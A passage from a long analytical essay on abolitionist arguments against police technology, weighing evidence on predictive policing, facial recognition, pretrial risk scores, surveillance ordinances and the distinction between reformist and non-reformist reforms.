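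An auditor who tested PredPol for bias would examine the first two layers. The test might show that the boxes fell too often on Black neighbourhoods, as The Markup's analysis did, and the developers might then move some of them. UCLA would still have its investment and the police their data feed. The test can't reveal that a university has invested in the company, which is something a student or professor can act on. The map is meant to help people find connections like this where they can apply pressure. According to Broken Pencil, the folded zine that accompanies the map has questions about who made an algorithm and who benefits, and a blank template on the back. Groups have used the method in campaigns over Palantir, bail reform and gang databases.

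The map can also help residents recognise a programme that returns under another name, because it shows which officials, companies and grants were behind the old one. Takahashi told Oulmane that Los Angeles police chose complicated names to deny the campaign a catchy slogan.

However, a line on a map is weaker evidence than a measurement. Putting a property developer in the institutional layer doesn't show that the developer changed any patrols, and activists would need emails, contracts or testimony to establish that. An audit can also find that a particular accusation against an algorithm is false. It is hard to imagine an Algorithmic Ecology doing the same for a police algorithm, because every such tool has funders and rests on some set of beliefs. The method works best as a way to decide where to look and whom to pressure. Khan says the problem is "much bigger" than the familiar "racist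 data in, racist data out" account, but the audits that support this account are still among the best evidence for what the community layer contains.

### The argument, premise by premise

Rahman's essay contains most of the abolitionist case against police technology. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The function of policing is to control marginalised groups.
2. Police technologies extend that function.
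3. Improving the technologies strengthens it.
4. People should therefore end the technologies, along with the policing, instead of improving them.

The first premise depends on what "function" means. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In his 2022 book on prison abolition, the philosopher Tommie Shelby applies a similar test to Davis's arguments. They have to show that oppression explains why prisons survive. Showing that prisons do terrible harm isn't enough, because reform might remove the harm. The blog essay *Does Shelby's functional analysis meet his own conditions for abolition?* (2026) quotes him: "The explanatory claim must ground the critical claim."

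Shelby accepts that many prisons are deeply unjust, but he thinks they can prevent serious crime. In *The Idea of Prison Abolition*, a review of Shelby's book, Wirts (2024) explains that Shelby favours radical reform because he thinks prisons can serve that purpose without the injustices. Shelby writes about prisons, but his objection also applies to police, who investigate murders as well as clear homeless people from pavements.

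Rahman answers by citing the history of American police, who helped settlers take land, caught people escaping slavery and broke strikes. But an institution's origins don't prove what it does now. Harvard, for example, was founded largely to educate clergymen, and few people would call that its function today.

Gilmore's work on California comes closer to meeting Shelby's test because it is about causes. The state's prison population grew nearly fivefold between 1982 and 2000, although crime had peaked in 1980. Gilmore argues that the state built prisons to make use of idle land, money and workers, and filled them with people the economy no longer employed. If she is right, crime control does not explain the growth, though it might still explain why California had prisons at all.

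The evidence on LASER is similarly mixed. The programme produced lists of people for police to watch, and Rahman reports that nearly half of them were Black, about five times the Black share of the city's population. This disparity is evidence of the programme's effect. Better evidence of its purpose is that its designers compared the people they targeted to "tumors", and that a 2016 report co-written by one of them proposed more targeted policing in areas with more African-American residents. The police department's inspector general found that a fifth of the "chronic offenders" on the lists had no past arrests, which is hard to reconcile with the programme's official aim, though careless record-keeping could also explain it.

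The evidence supports a weaker premise, that controlling marginalised groups is one function of policing. An abolitionist can base an argument on this premise if that function is inseparable in practice from the others, but Shelby would say that nobody has shown this.

The objection to the second premise is that the same technology could shrink the police. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that policing and prison do grave harm that reform can do little to remedy. It proposes that governments use algorithms to decide how to cut both. A state would rank its prisoners by predicted risk, release those with the lowest risk first and continue until further releases would raise crime. Police would give up the stops and patrols least likely to find anything. The article estimates that, without increasing crime, this approach could eliminate at least 40% of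 street stops made on suspicion, and that one algorithm published in 2018 could reduce pretrial detention by 18.5% to 41.9%.

The article also explains why such a policy could fail a fairness measure. In its hypothetical country, Black people are 12% of the population and 33% of a million prisoners. If they were imprisoned in proportion to their share of the population, there would be 120,000 Black prisoners instead of 330,000, so 210,000 people are in prison because of their race. An algorithm then cuts the prison population to 100,000, of whom 40% are Black. By the usual measure the system has become less fair, because the Black share has risen. But the number of people in prison because of their race has fallen by 87%, from 210,000 to 28,000.

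Abolitionists have good reason to like this arithmetic, because it counts how many people a system harms as well as how evenly it spreads the harm, as they do when they discuss patrols and stops. They can still object to the proposal, because it leaves the choice with officials who may prefer to use the algorithm differently. The 2018 study of pretrial detention, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that judges could use the same algorithm's predictions either to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, or to jail the same number and cut crime by up to 24.7%. *Abolition by Algorithm* concedes that no jurisdiction has achieved the reductions it describes, though many already use algorithms, and blames badly designed policies that legislators could easily correct.

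This reply fits Rahman's opening point that whether a technology is just depends mostly on who uses it. Fire hoses, for example, are harmless until police turn them on protesters. But that point also makes the second premise a prediction about how officials will behave, and a law requiring them to use the savings for releases could prove the prediction wrong.

Some members of the public would rather put the tools to other uses than abolish them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that its participants did not object to crime forecasting in itself and liked its potential for planning. They worried about feedback loops, and about police chasing crime from one place to the next without addressing its causes. They also hoped that other agencies could use the forecasts. A youth service that got the same map as the police might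 open a sports hall in an area marked on it. This would take the forecast away from the police, as abolitionists want, but keep the algorithm.

The third premise concerns reform, which Khan told Ugarte is "one of our biggest enemies" because it lets police rebrand what they do as accountable and transparent. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition learned this from its first campaign. When it formed in 2011, reformers wanted better rules for a national scheme that collects reports of suspicious behaviour, so that the scheme would not openly discriminate against Muslims. The coalition feared that neutral rules would empower police to watch anyone whose behaviour they found suspicious. Neutral rules could plausibly have this effect, because ending the explicit targeting of one group can also remove the most obvious reason for public opposition.

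Rahman gives an older example from the 1960s, when pictures of police using dogs and hoses on civil rights marchers shocked the public and Congress responded by funding more modern policing. The historian Naomi Murakawa argues that liberal reforms like this helped build the heavily armed forces that came later. In LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition says that Los Angeles police similarly used reform to absorb criticism and expand their use of data.

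These reforms backfired, but they don't show that all reforms do. The word "improving" covers very different changes. Sharper cameras and a cleaner reputation both help police do more. A binding seven-day limit on plate records restricts what they can do, even if it also makes the cameras more acceptable to the public. The premise holds for changes that help police do more but is doubtful for those that restrict them, which is why abolitionists have developed tests for partial reforms.

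*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports on interviews with academics, community organisations and public employees in the Chicago area about bias in a predictive policing tool. It finds that evidence of bias could affirm the status quo as easily as challenge it.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if ending the police would also do less harm than keeping them, since an institution can have an oppressive function and still prevent some murders. Whether it would do less harm depends mostly on crime and on what would replace the police. *Abolition by Algorithm* argues that indiscriminate cuts would hurt poor and non-white Americans most.

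The part of the conclusion about technology is easier to defend. Someone who agrees with Shelby about prisons and thinks police do necessary work can still conclude that a particular tool does more harm than good and that no reform will change this. Many people who want to ban facial recognition reason this way, so they share a goal with abolitionists without accepting the first premise.

### Whether AI can serve abolition

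Abolitionists who write about AI agree that making it more accurate will not solve the problem, but they disagree about whether any of the technology is worth keeping.

In *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*, Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2026) call for a complete break with "AI empire", their term for AI as a system of government that rests on racism, colonial control and the profit motive. They think critics have focused too much on visible harms such as mass surveillance and neglected the quieter ways algorithms make people docile. They dismiss most reforms as tweaks, but the alternatives they recommend include Indigenous computing, feminist teleconferencing and socialist cybernetics (the use of computers and feedback to run an economy for public benefit). They therefore reject who controls computing and for what purpose, rather than computing itself. Their proposal would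 be easier to act on if they said which present systems would have to go.

In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), the Brazilian computer scientist da Hora has a much more specific target, arguing that facial recognition is wrong in principle, even when it is accurate. The argument is based on how much information the software discards. The software starts with a surveillance image of about two million pixel values, turns and crops the face into a standard pose of 12,544 pixels, and reduces that to a template of 512 numbers. It reports a match if the similarity between those numbers and another face's passes a threshold that someone has chosen.

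Da Hora objects that the numbers replace the person. Replacing the question "Is this the same person?" with "Are these two sets of numbers close enough?" leaves no room for doubt, context or an answer from the person concerned. When Detroit police showed Robert Williams a picture of a shoplifter and he said it wasn't him, an officer replied, "The computer says it's you." Police held Williams for thirty hours. Da Hora calls this "computational epistemicide", adapting a term that the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro uses for the denial of Black people's authority as knowers. The analysis also applies to PredPol, which replaces a neighbourhood with a patrol box.

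An obvious objection is that every form of identification leaves things out. A passport number contains far less of a person than 512 measurements of their face. Da Hora anticipates this and says that the wrong comes from forcing people into a standard template, shaped by a racist history, when they have no say over the terms and a great deal to lose. If identification itself were the wrong, Da Hora argues, a thermometer would be violent too. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the institution's power as well as on the method. A person who unlocks her phone with her face goes through much the same steps, but she chose to do so and can type a code instead. The argument is therefore strongest against police and border agencies, and weaker as a case against every use of the mathematics.

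Da Hora accepts supporters' claim that facial recognition finds missing children, but denies that this justifies a permanent system for scanning whole populations, most of whom are neither missing nor suspected of a crime. This argument is stronger against live street cameras than against a single search for one child, which a government could allow without scanning everyone. Da Hora might answer that even one search needs a database of faces, and that the people in it seldom decide how police use it. Da Hora's position would also rule out activists' use of facial recognition to identify police officers.

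Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, are more hopeful. They are designing a system based on a language model for people who practise restorative and transformative justice. In restorative justice, a facilitator typically brings together someone who caused harm and the person they hurt to work out how to repair the harm. Transformative justice also tries to change the conditions that led to it. Abolitionists see both as possible replacements for courts and prisons.

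The team interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience, then held a "dreaming session" with six of them. The practitioners imagined being called to mediate a conflict and discussed how technology might help. They mostly wanted relief from paperwork, such as drafting emails and agendas. They also wanted statistics to show funders, someone to debrief with after a difficult session, and feedback based on an analysis of what people had said. None of the final uses would have the software deal directly with the people in a conflict.

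Wang and colleagues turned the practitioners' principles into questions for judging a model's answers, such as whether an answer avoids the language of punishment and treats everyone involved as able to take responsibility. They planned to give several models the same prompts ten times each and have people with relevant expertise compare the results. They also said they would choose the simplest model that met the practitioners' needs, because most practitioners have little money. They had not yet run the tests when they published the paper, so there is no evidence so far that any model does this work well.

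Some of the requests carry risks that a bias test would miss. If the software transcribes a session in which someone admits to an assault, police or prosecutors might try to obtain the transcript. A practice meant to keep people out of court could then produce evidence for a trial. A group could avoid this by using the software only for agendas and letters and never recording a session. Statistics for funders could also push practitioners to favour the results that are easiest to count.

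Tacheva and colleagues would probably object to the project's dependence on large AI companies, since the models it planned to test included those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Rahman's view that justice depends on the user is more compatible with the project. The two positions differ over whether AI is like a fire hose, which other people can use well, or like a prison, which does harm whoever runs it. A small model that a community group runs on its own computer is closer to the fire hose. A company's model that also serves police and the military is harder to classify, even if the group uses it only to write an agenda.

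Earl proposes that America's historically Black colleges and universities should lead in building alternatives. These institutions enrol 9% of Black undergraduates but account for 37% of the science, technology, engineering and mathematics degrees that Black Americans earn. Earl's list of useful tools, drawn from Benjamin, even includes algorithmic audits, if they also examine how a company develops its software. The alternatives would need funding, but when Earl looked at Howard University's new computing research awards for 2020, about half of the $15 million came from defence grants for work such as biometrics, and 1% went to research on the online abuse of Black people.

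## Which partial reforms abolitionists accept

No American city is close to shutting down its police department, so abolitionists spend much of their time on smaller changes. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the legal scholar Vincent Southerland quotes Mariame Kaba, who says she knows no abolitionist who opposes every reform. She asks whether a reform would make the system harder to dismantle later. Many abolitionists describe this as the difference between "reformist" and "non-reformist" reforms.

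### A term from the labour movement

The philosopher André Gorz coined "non-reformist reform" in the 1960s, in writing about capitalism. The legal scholar Amna Akbar explains in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* that Gorz did not expect capitalism to collapse by itself or workers to revolt spontaneously. Socialists therefore needed everyday demands that led towards socialism, but employers could absorb most improvements. A pay rise, for example, makes a factory job more bearable but leaves the owner in charge. Gorz wanted reforms that restricted the power of the state or of capital and were carried out or controlled by the people who demanded them.

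Ruth Wilson Gilmore applied the term "non-reformist reform" to prisons in 2007. She wanted changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control through criminalization". Akbar defines a non-reformist reform as one that undermines the existing system while pointing to a different one, and that draws on and builds the organised strength of ordinary people.

In abolitionist usage, a reformist reform improves a system while preserving or enlarging its reach. A non-reformist reform is a partial change that shrinks the system's power without making it harder to end later. These definitions leave out whether the change builds popular power. Suppose a police department drops its gunshot detectors because the vendor has raised the price. Surveillance has shrunk, as Gilmore wanted, but no residents have organised, and they are no better placed to stop the department from buying drones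 next year. Gorz and Akbar would give this change less credit than one won by a neighbourhood campaign.

### Four questions and five proposals

Critical Resistance (2022) turned the distinction into a chart that activists can use at a council meeting. The chart has four questions about a measure: whether it reduces police funding, whether it challenges the idea that police increase safety, whether it reduces the tools, tactics and technology that police have, and whether it reduces the scale of policing.

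Body cameras fail all of the chart's criteria. They cost money, they suggest that policing would keep people safe if officers did it properly, and they give police another tool, whose footage is often used for surveillance. Capping overtime pay for military exercises does much better. Critical Resistance also rejects prosecuting officers who kill, which many protesters demand. It argues that trials leave police budgets unchanged and present violent officers as exceptions, an argument that bereaved families may find hard to accept.

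An invented case shows how the questions apply to police technology. A city's police pay a company $200,000 a year for facial recognition, and the council is considering five proposals.

| Proposal | Less funding? | Challenges the idea that police increase safety? | Fewer tools? | Smaller scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | No | No | No | No |
| Oversight ordinance | No | Unclear | Only if the council refuses a tool | Unclear |
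| One-year moratorium | Unclear | Depends on the reason given | Yes, for a year | Unclear |
| Contract termination | Depends where the money goes | Depends on the reason given | Yes, until police find a substitute | Unclear |
| Ban with deletion of data | Depends where the money goes | Depends on the reason given | Yes | Probably |

A bias audit costs money, and the police keep the software while the auditors work. If the auditors find no disparity, the police can cite the result for years. If they find a large one, the council might cancel the contract, but that would be a separate decision.

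An oversight ordinance would require the police to get the council's approval for the software and report on its use each year. Opponents and the police chief would both get a public hearing, but the ordinance would not remove the software unless the council voted against it.

The moratorium would stop all searches for a year. However, the police would keep the contract, the trained staff and the stored face templates, so they could resume searching as soon as it expired. If the city kept paying the company, the moratorium would not save money.

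Ending the contract removes this product, but the police could buy another or ask a neighbouring department to run the searches. A ban that also requires deletion prevents the police from using a substitute and destroys the templates and search records. A later council could still repeal the ban, but the police would have to rebuild the system because its data had been deleted. Of the five options, this ban does best on these questions, though the arrest photographs would probably survive because police keep them for other purposes.

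The answer to the funding question is unclear for several of these proposals because cancelling a contract does not decide where the money goes. If the $200,000 stays in the police budget, it might pay for two more officers. The police would then have fewer tools but more staff, and the chart gives no way to weigh one against the other.

Whether a reform challenges the idea that police increase safety depends mostly on the campaign for it rather than the measure itself. A council might ban facial recognition because false matches waste detectives' time, or because residents have persuaded it that watching people does not make them safer. The text of the ban could be the same in both cases, but only the second reason challenges the idea.

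The chart's four questions don't cover who would avoid harm in the meantime. An audit that led to stricter rules on matching might have spared Porcha Woodruff her eleven hours in custody, yet the answer to all four questions is still no. A ban would also have spared her, if the council had been willing to pass one. By the chart's criteria, doing nothing is better than an audit even when those are the only realistic options.

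### Rewriting the rules on suspicious behaviour

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition faced a choice like this in its first campaign. In 2008 the Los Angeles police began filing Suspicious Activity Reports on behaviour that officers thought might be connected to terrorism, including legal behaviour such as photographing a building. Officers at a regional centre could pass the reports to the FBI and other agencies.

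In early 2012 the police revised the policy in Special Order 1. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and other groups asked for a stricter version before the programme resumed. They wanted officers to file reports only when they had reasonable suspicion of a crime. That standard would have excluded most reports of photography.

On 17 May the ACLU and two Muslim organisations met the police. One of the groups, the Muslim Public Affairs Council, announced "agreed upon reforms". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *There is no real substantive change* (2012) takes its title from Deputy Chief Michael Downing's description of those reforms. He said the police had added a federal definition, listed nine non-criminal behaviours separately from six criminal ones, and inserted a note. The coalition complained that the talks treated the programme as a problem only for Muslims, though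 it covered everyone in Los Angeles, including homeless people and undocumented immigrants.

The city's police commission approved a revised order in August. In *Los Angeles Police Commission Makes a Mockery of Community Concerns* (2012), the coalition objected that new language about constitutional rights did not fix the order's basic flaw, which was that police still treated innocent behaviour as suspicious. The coalition wanted the commission to rescind the order entirely.

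Later figures do not fully support either side. The commission's Office of the Inspector General, in *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024), counted 246 reports in 2015 and 22 in 2023, a fall of 91%. A January 2020 rule that officers must consult a specialist unit before filing may explain some of the fall, but about three-quarters of it came before the rule, as the annual total had dropped to 73 by 2019. The inspector general also suggested that some people may have reported directly to the FBI instead.

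The coalition had feared that neutral rules would help police watch more people, but the number of reports fell, at least from 2015 on. The figures do not cover the first years after the 2012 revision. The coalition can reply that the programme survived and that police could expand it again. The 2020 policy raised the number of reportable behaviours from 16 to 18, and photography is still one of them. Of the 29 reports that the department upheld in 2022 and 2023, 6 involved photography and 11 involved a threat. Of the 45 reports filed in those years, 7 concerned possible attacks on Jewish institutions. Complete rescission would also have ended the reports about threats and possible attacks, although police could still have investigated a threat as an ordinary crime.

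### Ordinances that make police ask first

The next dispute was over a model ordinance that the ACLU's California affiliates published in November 2014. It would require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police acquired it. Through a records request, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition obtained emails in which Peter Bibring, an ACLU lawyer, sent a draft to Deputy Chief Downing that October and invited his suggestions. At a coalition meeting in February 2015, Bibring acknowledged that the ACLU had done no community outreach while writing the ordinance. In an *Open Letter to ACLU* (2015), the coalition and four other groups told the ACLU to stop promoting it.

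Consulting the police was a poor start for a law meant to give communities control, though it does not make a law bad, since drafters need to know what the police will resist. The coalition's main objection would have applied to any draft. In June 2016 Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco, passed an ordinance of this kind. AlterNet's *How Do You Stop the Surveillance State from Spreading?* (2016) quotes Hamid Khan's complaint that the ordinance set out how police could acquire technology but not how anyone could prohibit it.

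Shahid Buttar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that police were already buying these technologies without any ordinance. Bibring compared the law to collecting data on police stops, which does not endorse racial profiling. Both replies are strong when the alternative is secrecy, but weaker when police can answer later complaints by pointing to an official vote, as Khan expected they would.

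Khan suggested that the ACLU could get the same information through public records requests. In principle it could, but Ben Camacho had to sue to get the Los Angeles officers' photographs. A legally required annual report would save activists some of that work. Santa Clara's reports must also cover complaints, data sharing and whether each technology has achieved its purpose, details that an ordinary purchase record would not include.

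The coalition helped defeat an ordinance in Los Angeles in 2017 and then a state bill. In *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020), it called such laws "surveillance bureaucracy". One of its targets was New York's POST Act, which requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and accept comments for 45 days. The police must consider the comments but need not change anything. The coalition would still accept a law that took away a single police tool, but not one that set out how the police could get it. In the same statement, it calls for bans on police surveillance of faces, movement, association, expression and young people.

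The evidence that ordinances increase transparency is stronger than the evidence that they stop surveillance technology. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) said police documents showed that ordinances had prevented secret agreements between police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. A 2021 report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, found at least 15 places with such laws and significant gains in transparency where they had succeeded. In many places it was too early to judge, and New York's police had barely complied. A Lawfare review of local surveillance laws found them promising but recommended that cities do more about vendors that hide their products behind nondisclosure agreements.

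Southerland, an abolitionist, counts more than 20 places with these laws. Apart from bans on particular tools, he finds "scant evidence" that they have been central to stopping police technology. His opening example is Digidog, a robot that the New York police acquired in 2020 and gave up the next year after a public outcry. He doubts the outcry would have succeeded without the George Floyd protests. He still thinks activists should use the ordinances, because the information they produce can support a campaign and a city can amend a weak law to give more power to the people police watch most.

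San Francisco's 2019 ordinance complicates the dispute because it both banned facial recognition and created an approval process for other surveillance tools. Abolitionists could not support the ban without also helping to set up the bureaucracy that the coalition opposes. Separate votes would have been easier for the movement to judge, but councils often bundle measures to get them passed.

The groups sometimes agree. More than two dozen organisations, including an ACLU affiliate, later joined the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in rejecting a police proposal for a community advisory board on technology. But their aims differ. The ACLU of Massachusetts says in *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, which it updated in May 2026, that police should need "community buy-in" before they acquire new technology, whereas the coalition does not want police to have that buy-in.

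### The reversal on pretrial risk scores

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a leading non-profit in the campaign against cash bail, was a prominent supporter of risk scores but later changed its mind. Cash bail keeps people in jail because they cannot pay, and in the 2010s many campaigners against it proposed scores as a replacement, so that judges could release people with low scores without asking for money. In 2017 the institute graded every state on pretrial justice, basing part of the grade on how many residents lived in a county that used a scoring tool.

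New Jersey received the only A. That January it had almost eliminated cash bail and adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool that many courts use. The number of people in its jails awaiting trial fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The score can't account for the whole fall, because the same reforms set deadlines for trials and required judges to presume release in most cases, and much of the fall came before 2017. Thousands fewer people were in jail, but the racial disparity remained, with Black people making up about 54% of the jail population both before and after the change.

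Kentucky had less success after it began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly. The increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations said in a joint statement, published through the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, that courts should not use pretrial risk scores, because the tools rely on data from a system that arrests and convicts people unequally. For places that already used them, the groups set conditions. A tool should never recommend detention. If it did not recommend immediate release, the defendant should get a full hearing, with a lawyer who could challenge the score. Independent experts should test the tool regularly, with advice from the community. An abolitionist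 could call these conditions a reformist reform, because they regulate the scores instead of ending them.

The Pretrial Justice Institute reversed its position on risk scores in February 2020, saying that they could no longer be part of the solution, however well designed, because their data reflected structural racism and their use deepened inequality. The institute objected to unequal treatment but had not become abolitionist, while the organisers who turned down Barabas's audit project objected to the exclusive focus on defendants. By then the tools had spread across the country, and the institute could not make courts give them up. This supports the abolitionist warning that a reform which adds a tool may be hard to withdraw.

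Opposing risk scores could also mean keeping cash bail. The ACLU's California affiliates had backed an earlier version of the state's plan to replace cash bail with risk scores, but opposed the final law. Some civil rights groups campaigned against the law in a 2020 referendum alongside the bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business. Voters rejected the law, and California kept cash bail. Illinois, by contrast, ended cash bail completely in 2023 and barred judges from detaining anyone based on a score alone.

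### How sharp the line needs to be

California's vote illustrates a problem Daniel Fryer raises in *Reforming Abolition*, a *Michigan Law Review* article. Fryer is sympathetic to abolition but thinks abolitionists choose their allies by the wrong standard. They reject people who would keep some prisons, even those who share their reasons, such as racial equality and public investment in housing. But they may welcome a libertarian who wants to abolish police and prisons and would not fund anything to replace them.

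Fryer fears that politicians will take only the part of a demand they like. In the 1970s, for example, Black leaders asked for both tougher penalties and spending on the causes of crime, but got only the penalties. A campaign against police technology runs a similar risk if it allies with people who only want lower taxes, because it might get a contract cancelled without getting a youth centre funded.

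He makes three objections to the distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms. The first is that the distinction is no clearer than the word "abolition". Ending cash bail, for example, attacks pretrial detention but may also make prison after a conviction seem more legitimate, as could anything short of complete abolition.

Fryer also objects that the distinction can lead abolitionists to reject reforms that help people now. Gilmore opposed Proposition 47, a California measure that reduced some felonies to misdemeanours, arguing that it reinforced the idea that some people deserve prison. Courts resentenced and released almost 4,700 people under it within three years. Fryer sees no good reason to leave someone in a cell for a goal that many abolitionists admit they may never reach.

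The third objection is strategic, since a modest reform can unite people and give them confidence, while a radical demand can divide them. Fryer also points out that abolitionists already try to reform other institutions with oppressive histories, including the courts and the Constitution, so they need a reason beyond history for treating police and prisons differently.

Akbar accepts much of the first objection. In *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, she calls the lines "blurry" and gives the example of a campaign to cut a police budget by 5%. An abolitionist group may support the cut as a step towards ending the police, while a reformist ally hopes it will restore the department to its proper size. Akbar considers the demand non-reformist only if it is part of a longer struggle that builds people's power, which she thinks movements can judge better than an academic can. *What Does Critical Race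 Theory Teach Us About Non-Reformist Reforms?*, by Fanna Gamal, another legal scholar, similarly describes non-reformist reform as a practice rather than a "self-evident formula".

This answer implies that a reform's text isn't enough to classify it, which weakens Critical Resistance's chart as a scoring system. It also makes the theory hard to test. If a 5% cut leads to no further cuts, an abolitionist can say that the struggle around it was too weak, and if more cuts follow, they can call it non-reformist. The distinction is more useful to organisers planning a campaign than to councillors deciding how to vote on an immediate proposal.

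Abolitionists have a better reply to Fryer's second objection, because relief for some people can prolong the system that harms others. *The Reformist Trap* (2025) makes this argument against the legal scholar Judith Resnik, who proposes that punishment should not ruin the people it confines. In the essay's words, if prisons can "incarcerate without destroying, then the system can continue". This danger is real, but it depends on what voters and officials do later, while the 4,700 releases had already happened. Anyone who would refuse such a benefit needs good evidence that the reform will keep more people in prison in the long run.

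Abolitionists can often accept a reform and keep campaigning for abolition. Suppose a town offers to delete its licence plate records after seven days. Residents who want the cameras gone could accept the offer and demand their removal again at the next council meeting. They would have more reason to refuse if the council wanted them to endorse the cameras in exchange.

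## The public safety objection

If a campaign gets a town's plate readers taken down, thieves may steal more cars there. Abolitionists have to take this possibility seriously. If police tools prevent crimes or help to solve them, removing the tools harms people, many of whom live in the neighbourhoods the movements speak for. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population but more than half of the country's murder victims.

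Research on police numbers strengthens the objection. The economist Aaron Chalfin and colleagues analysed data from 242 cities for 1981 to 2018. They estimated that a city prevents about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers it adds, and that the benefit per person is twice as large for Black residents as for white residents. They also found that bigger forces make more arrests for minor offences, disproportionately of Black people.

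Rising crime can quickly weaken support for a ban. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that Virginia was about to lift a year-old ban on local police use of the technology. New Orleans, where homicide reports had risen 67% in two years, was considering the same step. Developers of the software had also been lobbying. But a rise in murders does not show that face matching would have prevented them, and the evidence varies a great deal between tools.

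### Patrol forecasts

The best evidence for PredPol comes from a trial that its developers helped to run. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports 510 days of results from three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Five of its seven authors owned stock in PredPol, and two of the five had co-founded the company. In the trial, the software and a human analyst each marked boxes on a map. A random draw decided whose map officers would use that day, and the officers did not know which one they had.

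The software predicted crime more accurately than the analyst did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues found that 4.7% of burglaries and car crimes fell inside the software's boxes on days when officers followed the analyst's map. On days when officers followed the software's map, 2.1% fell inside the analyst's boxes. Random boxes would have contained 1%.

The effect on crime is less clear. Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crimes with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. They calculated that average levels of patrol in the software's boxes prevented 4.3 of about 58 crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction compared with no patrols there. By the same method, patrols in the analyst's boxes prevented about two crimes a week, which could be due to chance.

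The trial does not establish that the 7.4% is an improvement on the analysts' patrols, although CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates the PredPol model "Promising", presents it as one. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate might vary by chance. Officers also visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they have less of it on days with many crimes. Some of the link between more patrolling and less crime may therefore exist because less crime leaves officers more time to patrol.

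In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used federal money to test their own crime-forecasting model in three districts. In three similar districts, they sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. Both groups had money for overtime. RAND, a research organisation with no stake in the software, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts, but the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

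The one encouraging result in Shreveport was that property crime in two of the forecast districts fell 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. Officers there stopped people who broke minor ordinances or seemed suspicious, asked them about local crimes, and searched those with warrants or serious records. The effort later dwindled, and the gain disappeared. RAND could not tell what had caused the fall, but if it was the stops, the benefit came from a kind of policing that abolitionists particularly object to.

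The software looks more effective in simple before-and-after comparisons. In 2013 crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two Atlanta zones that tried PredPol, but the R Street Institute concludes that more rigorous tests produce more modest findings. A later randomised trial in Philadelphia did find fewer property crimes when marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the size of the effect is uncertain.

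### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was supposed to prevent shootings, a more important aim than stopping car break-ins. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a federally funded evaluation by RAND researchers, followed the 426 people on the 2013 version for a year and used propensity score matching to compare them with similar people who were not on the list.

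Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot or killed. It did make them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests. The police told Saunders and colleagues that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. A programme meant partly to protect potential victims may therefore have worked mainly as a source of leads.

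It also missed almost everyone who needed protection, as only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. People on it were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but more than 99% of them survived the year. District commanders had almost no guidance on how to use the names, so most told officers to make contact with the people listed.

The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that RAND had tested an obsolete version and that the current one was more than three times as accurate. Anyone who evaluates changing software faces this complaint, and it is sometimes fair. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that nobody evaluated versions two to five. The programme received $3.8 million in federal grants and went almost two and a half years without updating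 its scores. It scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but left out gunshot victims who had never been arrested.

### Faces, plates and gunshots

Facial recognition has more favourable evidence on violence. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* covers 268 cities that adopted the technology at different times between 1997 and 2020. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and felony violence, and with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Comparing many cities is better than comparing one city before and after adoption, but other changes that police made around the same time could still explain the results.

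In the analysis, the cities that adopted facial recognition earliest had the largest reductions, even though early software was much less accurate. Police may get better at using the technology with practice, or the early adopters may have differed from other cities in some way the analysis did not account for.

In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues used 2016 data from 1,136 cities and linked facial recognition to more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. This result may be compatible with the first finding, since that one concerns only violent offences. Data from a single year are also weaker evidence of cause.

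Police sometimes claim more than the research supports. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, partly credits live facial recognition for the city's record-low murder rate in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Murders also fell sharply in the United States that year, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* projected that the national homicide rate would be the lowest in records going back to 1900. Because murders fell so widely, London's drop is weak evidence that facial recognition reduced them.

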